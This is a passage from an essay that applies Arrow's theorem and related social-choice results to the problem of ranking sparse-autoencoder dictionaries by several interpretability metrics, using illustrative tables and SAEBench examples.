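If dominance excludes too little, one alternative is a rule that combines all the metrics into a single ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet a set of conditions that look reasonable. Arrow was writing about voters' preferences, but Okasha applies the theorem to theory choice by treating each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) also treats the tasks in an AI benchmark as voters.

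For dictionaries, the theorem says that with at least three dictionaries and at least two metrics, no rule based only on the metrics' rankings meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every metric ranks P above Q, so does the overall ranking.
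- Non-dictatorship: no single metric always gets its way whenever it strictly prefers one dictionary to another.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of P and Q depends only on how each metric ranks those two.

The dominance rule fails the ordering condition. In the invented example, neither A nor B dominates the other, and the same is true of A and D. If we treat "neither dominates" as "equally good", then A is as good as both B and D, even though B is better than D.

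Relaxing the condition to allow this doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if ties need not be consistent in this way, the rules that meet the other conditions all give some group of voters a veto, meaning that the overall ranking never puts one option above another if anyone in that group strictly prefers the other. Under the dominance rule every metric has a veto, so even a random score can keep D from being excluded.

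Majority voting among the metrics fails the ordering condition in a different way. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a benchmark of older language models. On formal logic questions, the metrics rank three models as follows:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
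| Output length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Two of the three metrics rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates independence, because the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. On one history test, adding Llama-2, which had the lowest accuracy, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

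The other conditions hold to different degrees for dictionary metrics. Non-dictatorship, the condition that no single metric should decide the ranking, seems right, because ranking SAEs by reconstruction error alone would favour the densest ones. Okasha considers letting accuracy decide and using simplicity only to break ties, but he objects that the best fit to noisy data is often a bad theory. For SAEs, the other metrics would also almost never count under this rule, because two reconstruction errors are hardly ever exactly equal.

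Independence is also attractive, and dominance satisfies it, since whether B dominates D doesn't depend on any third dictionary.

Weak Pareto is only as reliable as the list of metrics, however undeniable it looks. In the toy model of absorption, the wrong dictionary had the same error as the correct one and a lower L0. If its error were also slightly lower, it would be better on both metrics, and weak Pareto would require us to rank it higher.

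Unrestricted domain is the hardest condition to defend. Gordienko and colleagues call it unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics are related in known ways. They show that majority voting works well if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be ordered so that each metric ranks one highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. SAEs of one type and width may come close to this when ordered by L0. In SAEBench, interpretability tends to be best at a low L0, SCR in the middle and RAVEL at a high L0. With an odd number of such metrics, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the median of the metrics' top candidates. This could help someone choose an L0, but different SAE types have no obvious order.

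Arrow's theorem still holds for many restricted sets of possible rankings, as Okasha (2015) points out in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. He makes this point while accepting that a theory's simplicity is fixed, so a rule need not handle cases in which it is different. A dictionary's width is similarly fixed, while its error depends on the network and the text. Nobody seems to have worked out whether the rankings that dictionary metrics can produce are restricted enough for the theorem not to apply.

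### Using the scores themselves

A more promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to use more information than rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility disappears if a rule can use the size of each person's gains and losses and compare them between people. Okasha applies this to theory choice. He notes that it is enough for every criterion to have a true zero and no negative values, since we can then compare percentage changes.

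L0 and reconstruction error meet this requirement. We could rank dictionaries by the product of the two, where lower is better. A scores 6, B and E score 10, C scores 12 and D scores 15. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions, and multiplying every error by a constant, as normalisation does, doesn't change the order.

But so does the rule $L_0 \times E^2$, and it ranks C first instead of A. Okasha draws the same conclusion about choosing between theories, that escaping Arrow's theorem brings back Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules. D comes last under both rules, so they still support excluding it.

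Some of SAEBench's other metrics don't fit this approach so easily. SCR is negative when zeroing latents makes the classifier worse. In automated interpretability, a judge that gets no information from the descriptions can still score far above zero, so a percentage improvement in the score doesn't mean much.

Another option is to replace scores with grades such as "good" and "fair", as *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes for theories. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) shows that infinitely many rules then meet conditions like Arrow's, and recommends Majority Judgment, which ranks theories by their median grade. In its example, Ptolemy's astronomy gets two "good" grades and a "fair", while Copernicus's gets a "very good", a "good" and a "bad". Both medians are "good", and a tie-breaking rule favours Ptolemy because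 his grades are closer together, but Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double.

One noisy metric rarely changes a median, which would be useful for SAEs. But a median can hide a serious fault. An SAE rated "good" on four metrics and "bad" on absorption would still be rated "good" overall.

### Weights, minimums and near-ties

The most familiar rule for combining metrics is a weighted sum. A noisy metric with a small weight has little influence on the sum, whereas under dominance a better score on that metric alone can keep a dictionary from being excluded. If all the weights are positive, a dominated dictionary never ranks first. Karvonen and colleagues reject a single score for SAEBench because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any combination would need "arbitrary weighting choices". They had already noted when they released the beta version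 that the best SAE depends on the task. These are good reasons not to publish one official ranking, but weaker objections to a researcher stating weights for a particular job.

Unlike dominance, minimum thresholds can exclude an undominated dictionary. They could rule out the dictionary whose latents never fire, and perhaps some of the mixed ones. Cutoffs are hard to choose because a dictionary just below one may be no worse than a dictionary just above it. For several metrics, however, a trivial baseline provides a natural minimum. In automated interpretability, this could be the score of a judge that always answers "no", and in RAVEL, the score of an edit that has no effect. An SAE should beat these baselines by more than the noise in the metric. Passing proves little, since SAEs with partly random components often pass too.

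The rule could also count near-ties as equal, so that P beats Q if it is clearly better on one metric and not clearly worse on any. This would stop the RAVEL lead of 0.008 from rescuing the soft-frozen SAE. With three or more metrics, though, near-ties can produce cycles. Suppose that higher scores are better and that differences of up to 0.03 count as ties:

| Invented SAE | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
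|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Z | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

X beats Y on metric 1, Y beats Z on metric 3, and Z beats X on metric 2, each by 0.04. All the other differences are 0.02, so they count as ties. Each SAE is dominated by another, so the frontier is empty. This can't happen under strict dominance, or under the near-tie rule with only two metrics.

### Metrics that answer a known failure

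A short list of metrics avoids some of these problems if each metric has its own justification. The best reason to add a metric is that it detects a known failure. An absorption metric, for example, detects a fault that improves sparsity.

Adding width as a score stops the infinitely wide lookup table from dominating useful SAEs, but the table itself remains undominated. If description length replaces L0 instead, the table is excluded. Its latents then need infinitely long names, so a plain list of the activation's numbers, which is also exact, dominates it.

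Description length also changes the comparison of the eight GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained. On L0 and error, the SAE with 49,152 latents dominated four narrower ones. But under the formula that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, with 7 bits for each latent's strength, description length rises with each increase in width, from about 584 bits per activation for the narrowest SAE to 1,035 for the widest. Error falls with each increase, so none of the eight is dominated. This seems right for the 3,072-latent SAE at least, since its latents help to explain those of the wider dictionary.

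Consistency across seeds addresses the problem of near-tied dictionaries that differ only by seed. If it were an additional score, the TopK SAE would no longer dominate the GPT-2 ReLU SAE, whose latents were more stable. But an additional score could never exclude an unstable dictionary, so requiring a minimum level of consistency may work better. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised network could supply the baseline, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents of such SAEs did not recur. Measuring consistency requires several training runs for each design, and a dictionary could pass despite a mistake that every run repeats, as may happen with absorption.

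A reasonable list of metrics might therefore contain description length, reconstruction error, absorption and RAVEL, with a minimum score required for consistency. Someone who wants to steer a model or detect concepts could justify a different list. If the four metrics were independent, about 17 of 40 SAEs would be undominated, and only a minimum score could exclude any of those 17.
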